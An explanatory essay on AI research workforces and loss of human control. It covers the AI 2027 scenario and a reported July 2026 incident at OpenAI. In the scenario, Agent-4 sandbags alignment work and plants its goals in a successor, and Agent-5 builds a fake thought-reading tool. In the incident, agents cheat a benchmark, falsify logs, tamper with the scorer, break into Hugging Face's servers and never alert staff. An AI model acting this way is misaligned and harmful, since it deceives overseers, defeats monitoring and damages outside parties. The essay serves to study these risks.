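Every step of the software loop can take place on the developer's machines with its permission. The copies propose a change, test it on the company's chips and train a successor, and the company loads the new weights onto the same accelerators. The population grows because each copy needs less computing power. Davidson and Houlden give an example that starts with 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed. After six years' worth of progress, the same hardware might run 30 million considerably more capable researchers, each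 thinking at 120 times human speed. An escaped copy would lose the training cluster, the experimental results and most of its fellow researchers, all of which the growth depends on.

Davidson and Houlden also assume that people never slow the loop down, even by pausing to understand new developments, check their safety or assess legal risks. At their median speed-up, software doubles about every 11 days, so a four-week safety review would take as long as two or three doublings. Pausing research for each review would lose much of the speed, but if research continued, the system under review would be out of date before the review ended. Eth and Davidson think people might hold progress near a steady rate by tightening the rules when it seemed too fast and loosening them when it seemed too slow.

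The same features that make escape unnecessary would tend to concentrate power. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare the software loop with slower loops in which AI also improves chip technology and eventually the whole chain of chip production. They expect a loop that includes the full chain to spread power across many countries and industries, because it depends on all of them. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company, since a single developer with enough chips can run it alone.

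A small lead could then become a very large one. If two companies are three months apart and the leader's progress becomes eight times as fast, the leader makes two years' worth of software progress before the other company reaches the point where the speed-up began. The other company might catch up if it could copy the leader's methods, but the leader would have a strong incentive to keep them secret. Governments might not notice the speed-up, because most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips or the computing power used for training. Eth and Davidson warn that such measures would quickly become outdated, since software could keep improving while the number of chips stayed the same.

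## The AI 2027 scenario, in which a misaligned workforce never leaves the company

Forethought models the number of copies in an AI workforce and assumes that they do the research their company wants. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a workforce that pursues its own goals. In the scenario, AI researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, gradually take control of the company's research and then of the US government's decisions, without having to break out of the company's data centres.

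*AI 2027* is a scenario published online in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the project. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's work as a story. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and is intended as a forecast, not a recommendation. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people at most intellectual work, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

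### From 200,000 copies to 300,000

In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a model that writes code better than any person and thinks about 30 times as fast. AI 2027 equates this workforce to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirtyfold, though a footnote's figure of about eight copies per coder would give 25,000. OpenBrain's algorithms now improve four times as fast as they would without AI. Since algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, overall progress roughly doubles.

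By June there are 250,000 copies, which use 6% of OpenBrain's computing power, while experiments use 25%. The copies work like a company inside the company, with managers and subdivisions. Algorithmic progress is ten times as fast as before. Human researchers mostly try to keep up with what the copies produce, but research would still slow by half if all the humans left.

Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and each copy is better at AI research than any person. Together they can do as much thinking as 15 million people, but algorithmic progress only reaches about 50 times its old speed because the copies have to wait for experiments.

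The Agent-3 workforce is modest in size. It is about seven times as large as the one on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and far smaller than the millions of slower copies that OpenAI's hardware could run. The scenario depends much more on each copy's abilities and goals than on the number of copies.

### How Agent-4 acquires the wrong goals

OpenBrain writes down how its models should behave in a document called the Spec. It trains the models to follow the Spec, but it cannot check whether they have adopted its principles or only learned to look as if they had.

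Agent-2, the model before Agent-3, is mostly aligned. Agent-3 is honest where the training process can check its answers, as with well-defined machine-learning tasks, and elsewhere tends to produce whatever looks good to the staff. It is misaligned but not plotting against anyone. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets much more training, in which huge teams of copies work together on long projects. Most of the reward is for success and only a small part is for honesty. Agent-3 does much of the grading, and Agent-4 soon learns how to look good to it.

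Agent-4 ends up with drives to succeed at tasks, advance AI, and gain knowledge and influence. It treats the Spec roughly as a chief executive treats regulations that get in the way of profit. AI 2027 describes this part as speculation and notes that there is no consensus on which goals such training would produce.

The company also can't read its models' reasoning. The models of 2025 reasoned by writing text that people could inspect. Agent-3 and Agent-4 instead pass long lists of internal numbers back into themselves, a method AI 2027 calls "neuralese". A token of text carries about 17 bits of information, while the internal state passed in its place contains thousands of numbers. This makes the models more capable, but people can no longer follow their reasoning, and Agent-3 can't follow Agent-4's. AI 2027 reports no known case, as of 2025, of a leading company using this method in its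 best models. It says that if the first AI to automate research still reasons mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook considerably better.

### How the staff find out

Some of OpenBrain's tests for misalignment are staged temptations called honeypots. In one, the model learns that the employee who monitors it has gone on sick leave. Agent-4 passes these tests because they are shorter and simpler than its real work, and it can tell that they are tests.

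Other evidence gets through:

- Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, and they get better at some alignment research. Noise normally makes a model worse. But if a model is deliberately doing a task badly, noise can disrupt the sabotage and let better work through.
- Probes, which are detectors trained on a model's internal activity during known bad behaviour, show that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover. It has reason to do so during alignment research, but the probes also go off during unrelated work.
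- Researchers have deliberately built misaligned models to see whether OpenBrain's methods could fix them. The methods fail on the worst cases, and those models behave well in training and differently afterwards.

Any of this could have an innocent explanation. Probes give false alarms, and the deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain would miss this kind of scheming, not that Agent-4 is scheming. The worried researchers still write a memo, and the safety team asks the company to freeze Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The leadership hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4.

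In AI 2027, humans catch the misaligned model, but the authors think it very plausible that nobody would.

### Why escape has little to offer

Agent-4 already has the computing power, colleagues and trust that an escaped copy would lack. Above all, OpenBrain has given it the job of designing its successor, Agent-5. If Agent-4 escaped, people would probably notice eventually, and it would lose that job.

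Kokotajlo and colleagues give three reasons why a misaligned model might try to escape anyway. It might find that it can't make its successor share its goals. The penalty for getting caught might be light, since a company in a race might hastily patch the remaining copies and carry on. Copies outside the company could also act faster because they wouldn't need anyone's approval. Kokotajlo and colleagues think escape is possible but not the most likely course, and they explore it in a later branch of their work.

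Much of the security in AI 2027 guards against theft or escape rather than misaligned AIs that stay inside the company. Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027, and OpenBrain responds by closing many of the fast internet connections to its data centres. Agent-3's weights are about ten terabytes, so a similar theft would now take more than three months. American officials worry that a rogue AI might escape and join forces with a foreign adversary. They and OpenBrain agree on an emergency system for shutting down a data centre if anyone detects something suspicious there. That system could stop Agent-4, but only if someone found its ordinary work suspicious enough to trigger a shutdown.

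### Shaping the successor through assigned work

In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain amends the Spec and does some retraining, which removes the warning signs but leaves Agent-4 misaligned.

Agent-4's main task is now the research needed to build Agent-5. The research on giving a successor its goals is much the same whatever those goals are, so Agent-4 can do most of the work openly. It holds back on the small part of alignment research that might solve OpenBrain's problem or expose its own scheming. When staff ask about its methods, it gives needlessly confusing explanations. About ten human alignment researchers, helped by Agent-3, have to oversee 300,000 copies that now think at 60 times human speed.

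Agent-4 can't fully work out its own values, so it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. In November 2027, OpenBrain deploys 400,000 copies of Agent-5 with a shared memory bank. Agent-5 designs much of the system meant to monitor it. It invents a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test case but then reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

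Agent-5 wins more freedom by ordinary persuasion. It shows the committee good results, offers officials useful advice and trades favours. According to the AI Futures Project, the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions but almost always gets it. It then reaches the outside world because the government deploys it in the economy and the armed forces. In 2029, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart design a joint successor, supposedly to keep the peace, and in 2030 that successor kills nearly everyone.

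### The ending in which people slow down

In the other ending, only two of the ten committee members vote differently, but that reverses the result. The committee locks the shared memory bank but doesn't shut Agent-4 down at first. The copies, by now half a million, have to send each other messages in English. Weaker models read all the messages and find many lies, which the alignment team uses to train a lie detector.

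OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times as much alignment expertise. They take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its research. At first, every copy claims that the work is too complicated for people to understand. The expert researchers keep asking about details, and the copies contradict one another because they can't coordinate their answers. These contradictions finally convince OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

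Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English. Its goals are still wrong, but any serious plotting would show up in its written thoughts. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and the researchers use what they read in its reasoning to build an aligned model, Safer-2.

The AI Futures Project considers this ending optimistic about the technical problems. One objection is that Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity, would be unlikely to let people lock its memory. The project accepts that this is a good objection. Two possible replies are that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at corporate politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 heard about the decision. The second reply is weak, since engineers would need to plan and test the lock on systems that Agent-4 is guarding.

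### Where people could have stopped it

The table lists the main opportunities in the race ending.

| Date in the story | What people could have done | Why they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Kept the models' reasoning in readable text | The new method made the models much more capable |
| April 2027 | Waited for conclusive tests before using Agent-3 to align the next model | Nobody had specific evidence against Agent-3 |
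| September 2027 | Frozen Agent-4 and gone back to Agent-3 | The evidence was circumstantial and DeepCent was two months behind |
| October 2027 | Voted to stop using Agent-4 | Six committee members thought that more training and monitoring would be enough |
| November 2027 | Refused to deploy Agent-5, or accepted China's offer of a pause | Agent-5 supplied reassuring evidence, and OpenBrain was winning |
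| December 2027 | Switched off Agent-5 | Almost nobody saw a reason to |

People knew about the workforce and had authorised it at each of these points. They lost the ability to direct it around September, when they could barely follow its work, but they could probably have stopped it until the end of the year. "AI 2027" describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

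The best chance to act was in September or October, when the staff had worrying evidence that did not come from Agent-4. After that, most of what the committee knew about the AI came from the AI itself, so waiting for stronger proof was a mistake.

### The assumptions behind the story

The plot depends on the copies acting together. AI 2027 describes Agent-4 as a single actor, on the expectation that its copies would be far more alike than the members of any human organisation and would have no real factions. In the scenario, an individual copy doesn't mind being shut down, because this happens constantly in the company's research, but the population as a whole tries to preserve itself, as companies and bureaucracies do.

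Identical weights make similar goals likely, but similar goals aren't enough for a conspiracy, because copies can't see each other's contexts. The slowdown ending depends on this, since copies that all want to hide the same secret contradict each other once they can't communicate. A developer could therefore prevent much of the danger by controlling how its copies communicate, even if it can't fix their goals. This would slow work somewhat, because a shared memory bank is useful for honest research too.

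Another doubt concerns the handover to Agent-5. In about a month, Agent-4 learns to pass on its goals well enough to let a more powerful system act for it, which no human team has managed. A misaligned model might reasonably fear its successor as much as people do. One reply is that a month at 60 times human speed gives every copy five years of thinking. Agent-4 also chooses research on the inner workings of models, which needs many ideas and relatively little computing power, so slow experiments matter less. This is a reasonable answer on speed, but it doesn't show that people or AI can solve the problem.

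The plot also needs people to trust research that the AI has done on itself. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats such stories as races between AI's growing ability to evade monitors and its growing ability to build them. People need the AI's help to keep up. If they fall behind, they can no longer trust the tools they rely on, and the loss of control becomes stable. The outcome depends on which ability grows faster and on whether the AI really helps, and EleutherAI considers this very hard to settle.

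In the story, Agent-3 is a useful monitor because it is misaligned without being hostile. Agent-4 later has the job of monitoring Agent-5, but it doesn't help because the two are colluding. Real AI companies already depend on similar arrangements, such as Claude reviewing code that Claude wrote. Whether this works depends on whether the monitoring model has a reason to protect the one it monitors, which is harder to test than its skill at finding bugs.

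Finally, the race has to be close enough to make a pause look reckless. OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent decides the argument against pausing in September and again in October. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead but later regains it, because the President closes the main American rivals' AI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. That raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%, five times as much as DeepCent has. So in AI 2027 OpenBrain can pause without permanently losing its lead, but only with an extraordinary intervention by the government.

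The number of competitors could also change the story. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant on the authors' blog, begins 2027 with a four-way race instead of one clear leader. With several companies close together, each has less to gain from slowing down alone. A misaligned AI in one of them would also have to deal with powerful AI systems that don't share its goals.

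### How the forecast compared with events

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its forecasts for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that the measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, Agent-4 arrives 29 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after about 45 months, at the start of 2029.

One reason for the gap was that AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was already helping. A METR study published after the scenario found that AI tools were slowing programmers down. The AI Futures Project now accepts that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, and thinks AI's help reached about that level only late in the year.

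The comparison with the scenario changed on 10 November 2026, just after METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if so, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario reaches that speed at about the time Agent-3 arrives.

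Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. In the scenario, this happens in August 2027. Before METR's estimate, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

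The February result averaged many predictions, while the November result concerns one quantity at one company. If the true speed-up were 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, and AI had caused 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by about a quarter. The scenario expected that in early 2026, so the real world would be months behind. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

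None of this tests the scenario's claims about Agent-4's goals. If AI research speeds up on schedule, there will be less time to find out whether the models doing it are aligned, but faster research isn't evidence that they are misaligned.

### An obedient workforce that answers to a few people

In the slowdown ending, the alignment problem is solved, and OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of superhuman researchers that follow orders. The Spec is vague about whose orders count, but it seems to put the company's leadership at the top. A separate report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), examines the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power. The AI Futures Project gives its own account of how they might do it.

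A leader normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. An executive who replaced staff with loyal AI would depend on far fewer of them. If the same AI also controlled drones and robots stronger than the human army, a coup would no longer need willing soldiers. A leader could also gain power more quietly, by keeping the best political advice for themselves or giving rivals subtly sabotaged advice.

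People inside the company could get control of the AI in two main ways. A few executives and security staff could give the models a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the company but actually serve this group, and then tell those models to build the same loyalty into the next generation. Someone could also openly use a formal position. If the Spec tells the models to obey the chief executive, the chief executive can order them to make their successors secretly loyal. AI 2027 suggests that this might not be illegal, so training the models to obey the law might not prevent it.

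Agent-4 uses the same method in the race ending. Whoever directs the workforce that builds the next model can influence what that model wants, and neither a disloyal AI nor a disloyal executive has to move the weights. Some of the same defences therefore work against both. In the story, a few people at OpenBrain think about seizing power, but they fear that their allies would betray them. The models' readable reasoning would also make a secret loyalty much easier to discover.

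The committee adds rules that protect its members from each other. All members must approve changes to the Spec, the models must not help with unapproved attempts to change their successors' goals, and every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI. The committee consists of five to ten technology executives and about as many officials, including the President, and the public has no vote on it. When voters ask the Vice President during the 2028 election campaign who controls the AI, he mentions a group of experts and gives no details. His opponent wants Congress to take charge, but he says Congress would be too slow.

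"Human control" can mean very different things for the committee and for the public. The committee knows about the workforce, has authorised it, and can direct and stop it. Most Americans can no more direct or stop it than they could a misaligned AI, although the committee may treat them much better. AI 2027 argues that the committee would eventually have to give up this power or use it to end democracy, but does not say which it would do. Congress could probably force that choice only if the committee were divided, because a united committee would have every AI in the government, industry and the armed forces on its side.

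## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI worked together to cheat on a test. This was a much narrower purpose than that of the Agent-4 copies in AI 2027, which work together because training has given them the same hidden goals. OpenAI had started the agents separately and intended to keep them apart, but they found one another through a server they all used. In about five days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case of a developer's own instances organising themselves without permission.

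### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". In some tasks, which the benchmark's creators estimate at 30–40% of the total, the flaw doesn't lead to the flag, so nobody could solve them as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%.

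From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. About 90% of the agents that later joined the group ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to see everything the models could do.

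The sandboxes all fetched software packages from one internal server. That server didn't keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could notice traces of other agents and leave text where they would find it.

Most agents never joined the group. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 that joined were at most 6% of the total. They were mostly stuck, since 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

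### Who investigated, and what they could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
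|---|---|---|
| Period | Almost entirely 7–13 July | April to late July |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and the contents of the message board | Its own security records, test runs and training runs |
| Covers little or nothing of | Training, OpenAI's response, and break-ins at OpenAI after 13 July | How the agents divided up work |
| Main weakness | AI agents did most of the reading, and OpenAI could redact the report | OpenAI was investigating itself |

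Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, apart from about $400,000 of free computing for their analysis. They believe their data cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the main board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying but can't rule that out. They found that it made mistakes, often sided with the agents it was reading about, and may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. The messages and reasoning they quote are solid evidence, but their counts of who was doing what are rougher.

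The two investigations also conflict over log tampering. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, while OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. One of these accounts is wrong unless they refer to different logs.

### Two months of earlier signs

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note on the package server asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents came across such notes and added their own.

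OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training its models to share work with subagents through an official tool. Some models learned to improvise a channel when the tool was missing, and training then reinforced the behaviour. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

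A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages. It also closed the weaknesses it had found, and it resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant.

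The new agents had a new message board within a day. Erasing the old one deleted the earlier agents' messages, but the tendency to look for other agents remained because it was in the weights.

### From a request for help to a division of labour

The main board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a short request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

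Within an hour of the first post, one agent had suggested how to calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. Another agent, whose task was solvable, soon confirmed that the calculation worked. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these flags. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a model would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent the following days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not have.

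This mistaken belief shaped the whole organisation. The agents called any agent that had already seen its calculated flag "poisoned", because they expected the examiner to find the flag in its record. They therefore had to work out how to make a cheat look like honest work and how to rescue the poisoned agents.

About ten hours after the first post, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its projects.

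The successor delegated hundreds of assignments of three broad kinds: swapping the programs under attack for easier ones, altering the records of the agents' work, and interfering with the scoring. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent close to 20% of all assignments on 9 July, about 10% over its active periods and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. Recipients often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

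One of the 1,200 agents sent a tenth of the assignments, which is a lot for a single agent, but the rest came from elsewhere. This was a looser arrangement than the hierarchy of managers in AI 2027.

### Rules, conflicts and mistakes

The successor wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". Agents with the same task formed teams, and the group developed rules for shared resources, each of which had an owner. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait, or VETO to block a plan.

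In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. Another agent had a backup, but the rule allowed only the owner to write to the file. That agent looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file. The owner later returned, thanked it and agreed to leave the file alone.

Other cases went worse. One agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking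 the signature.

Some of the conventions seem to have arisen because the agents had identical weights. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. No agent ever wrote to the first mailbox, but the second came into use and other agents copied it. Mailboxes eventually held about 19,500 messages.

The rules sometimes restrained the agents. One agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. Both were taking part in a project that broke much more serious rules, and they asked each other for permission rather than asking anyone at OpenAI or stopping. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

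### Agents that risked their own tasks

Scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so no agent could observe the scoring directly. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would watch the scorer and report to the board. The report could help only the other agents, and a fault in the program might make the agent that wrote it fail.

Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on 9 July, and a few of their reports got through. Interest then faded until the successor assigned other agents to continue the project and recruit volunteers. Many attempts failed on 10 July. Early on 11 July, after several agents had contributed code, one volunteer's program reported the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agent that had first suggested the idea deleted its own program minutes before submitting because it judged the risk too high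 for such a small benefit.

Other experiments were more dangerous for the volunteer. Some agents agreed to disable the program they were supposed to attack, hoping the system would reload an easier version. If it didn't, they could not finish their task. One agent agreed, then asked for two more hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, saying the result would save "hundreds" of agents, and it decided to go ahead. Earlier, an agent had tried to make its own virtual machine restart and stopped responding. After about ten minutes, the others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

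In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra discusses whether these were really sacrifices. Sceptics point out that a poisoned agent expected to fail anyway, so it had little to lose. That fits many of the cases, since recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and told poisoned ones that they had no score to lose. It is a weaker explanation for the volunteer that gave up a very large remaining budget, though that agent also thought its chances were near zero.

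The sceptics' explanation doesn't cover ordinary helpfulness either. Agents usually shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that used the others' work without contributing. This doesn't require loyalty, since OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate and the agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Agents trained to work well in teams may also do so in teams their developer did not set up.

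### Whether the organisation helped

The group did some things that a single agent could not have done, such as learning about the scorer from agents that had already shut down. But it never found a general way past the scorer in the period Wijk and colleagues studied. They say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents towards their goal and how much distracted them.

Efforts to predict when the agents' virtual machines would restart are an example of the second kind. The agents hoped that a restart might reload their programs or erase part of a record. One announced a schedule based on very little data, and others soon disproved it. Later, another agent warned of an approaching wave of restarts and persuaded several agents to hurry their experiments, but the wave did not come when it had predicted. The agents then built an automatic system to record restarts, a sensible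 response that produced only a minor finding.

In Anthropic's sanctioned experiments, a server returned a score for each attempt. The OpenAI agents had no such feedback, so they couldn't find out that their first cheat was good enough. Having a thousand instances didn't help them discover the mistake, because they had all read the same paper in the same way.

### How the group turned to Hugging Face

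The agents thought that Hugging Face might host data from other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the agent gained access to files on one of the company's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.

Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% soon joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack. OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

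The successor sent some assignments but did not lead the attack. New coordinators emerged, including the first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and agents specialised in different parts of the work. So the group could change both its project and its leaders within hours.

An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour gives some idea of why they did. Most had several reasons:

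- 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or getting access to it.
- 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records in private datasets.
- 25 had an assignment from another agent.
- 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group.

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. They conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. The difference matters little to Hugging Face, but an agent that wants the answers needs to do less than one trying to deceive its examiner. The list also suggests that most agents joined without being told to, after reading on the board that the attack was working.

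Many of the agents recognised that the activity was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and stayed out, which was rare. However, near-unanimity among copies of one model is weaker evidence of persuasion than it would be among 533 people.

### The night many of the runs ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. They came from two batches that had started at different times. The eleven agents that the AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that morning.

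OpenAI's report does not explain why the runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues don't know. They suspect that some outside process killed the runs, because they saw no agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out together. It is unlikely that anyone ended the runs to stop the attack, because OpenAI's monitoring had not yet connected any of its agents with Hugging Face.

Activity on the board dropped sharply, partly because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Most of the agents that stopped probably never submitted an answer, so nobody knows whether their cheating would have worked.

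The attack continued after the group lost its coordinators. OpenAI's timeline shows the remaining agents collecting more credentials and private data on 12 July and copying source code early on 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access that day. By then, another agent had become an important coordinator. The techniques and credentials were on the board, where any instance could find them, so the group did not depend on particular agents the way a human organisation depends on experienced staff.

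On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access there. Agents also gained control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's cloud. Cotra reads OpenAI's timeline as showing that these later agents got the easier programs to load, which the first group had failed to do. OpenAI says it found no evidence that any of its workloads ran the substitute planted on 9 July.

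That day's activity on OpenAI's own systems finally triggered an alert at 12:03 UTC. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had detected itself and disclosed four days earlier. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the research model's family, except for one version that it found and stopped on 29 July.

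### What left OpenAI

Both reports describe agents working from OpenAI's research environment throughout. The model ran on OpenAI's hardware, but its commands took effect on Hugging Face's servers, in a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal, and in an account at a third company that OpenAI does not name. The agents ran small programs on some of these outside machines and stored files on others. Credentials, stolen data and a key to OpenAI's package server also ended up outside OpenAI.

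Neither report describes an agent copying a model's weights out of OpenAI or starting a model on outside hardware. That is good reason to think no weights left OpenAI, but the company does not state this outright. The agents on 19 July read 956 stored passwords and keys, during a period that Wijk and colleagues did not examine. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them, a sensible precaution whether or not anything had happened to the weights.

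On this evidence, the agents did not escape. The group also did not need to replicate to grow, because OpenAI had already started all the agents and they only had to find the board. OpenAI knew about the individual agents and had authorised them, but it had neither recognised nor authorised the group, which makes the group close to METR's idea of a rogue deployment. OpenAI took eleven days from the first post on the main board to understand what was happening, and could then stop the agents within hours.

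### How close this came to a takeover

Cotra wrote afterwards, as a personal opinion, that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She has in mind a takeover from inside the developer, in which a hidden group of agents weakens the systems meant to detect it and draws in newer models, while the company hands more and more of its work to the same models. She expected that agents could probably set up such a group within about six months. Some readers mistook this for a forecast of a takeover within six months.

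Others see a more ordinary failure. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some readers of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines that were not connected to each other or the internet.

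Impossible tasks explain which agents looked for a way to cheat, but they are a poor reason to call the incident rare, because a company with tens of thousands of agents will regularly give some of them tasks that can't be done. ExploitGym's creators had said that many tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make every problem solvable in training runs as large as its own. The first notes in May came from agents doing quite different work.

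The argument about isolation is stronger, because the group would not have formed without the shared server. But a developer can't isolate agents that are supposed to cooperate. Agents doing a company's research need shared files, messages and packages, and often benefit from reading what earlier agents wrote, so the developer has to rely more on monitoring and on the models' dispositions.

OpenAI has two encouraging results. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its products. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both results come from replaying or imitating an incident whose details OpenAI already knew, so they are weaker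 evidence about the next one. The monitoring also works only if agents keep reasoning in readable text, and these agents made almost no effort to disguise their reasoning.

That openness counts against Cotra's "halfway" claim. The agents planned openly, only rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and pursued a goal that stopped mattering once the test was over. A group trying to control OpenAI would need a lasting goal and would have to keep it secret for months. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have tried to fool human investigators if they had happened to focus on the investigators instead of a scorer. The incident supports her more on scale and cooperation, where it went far beyond earlier cases, than on ambition.

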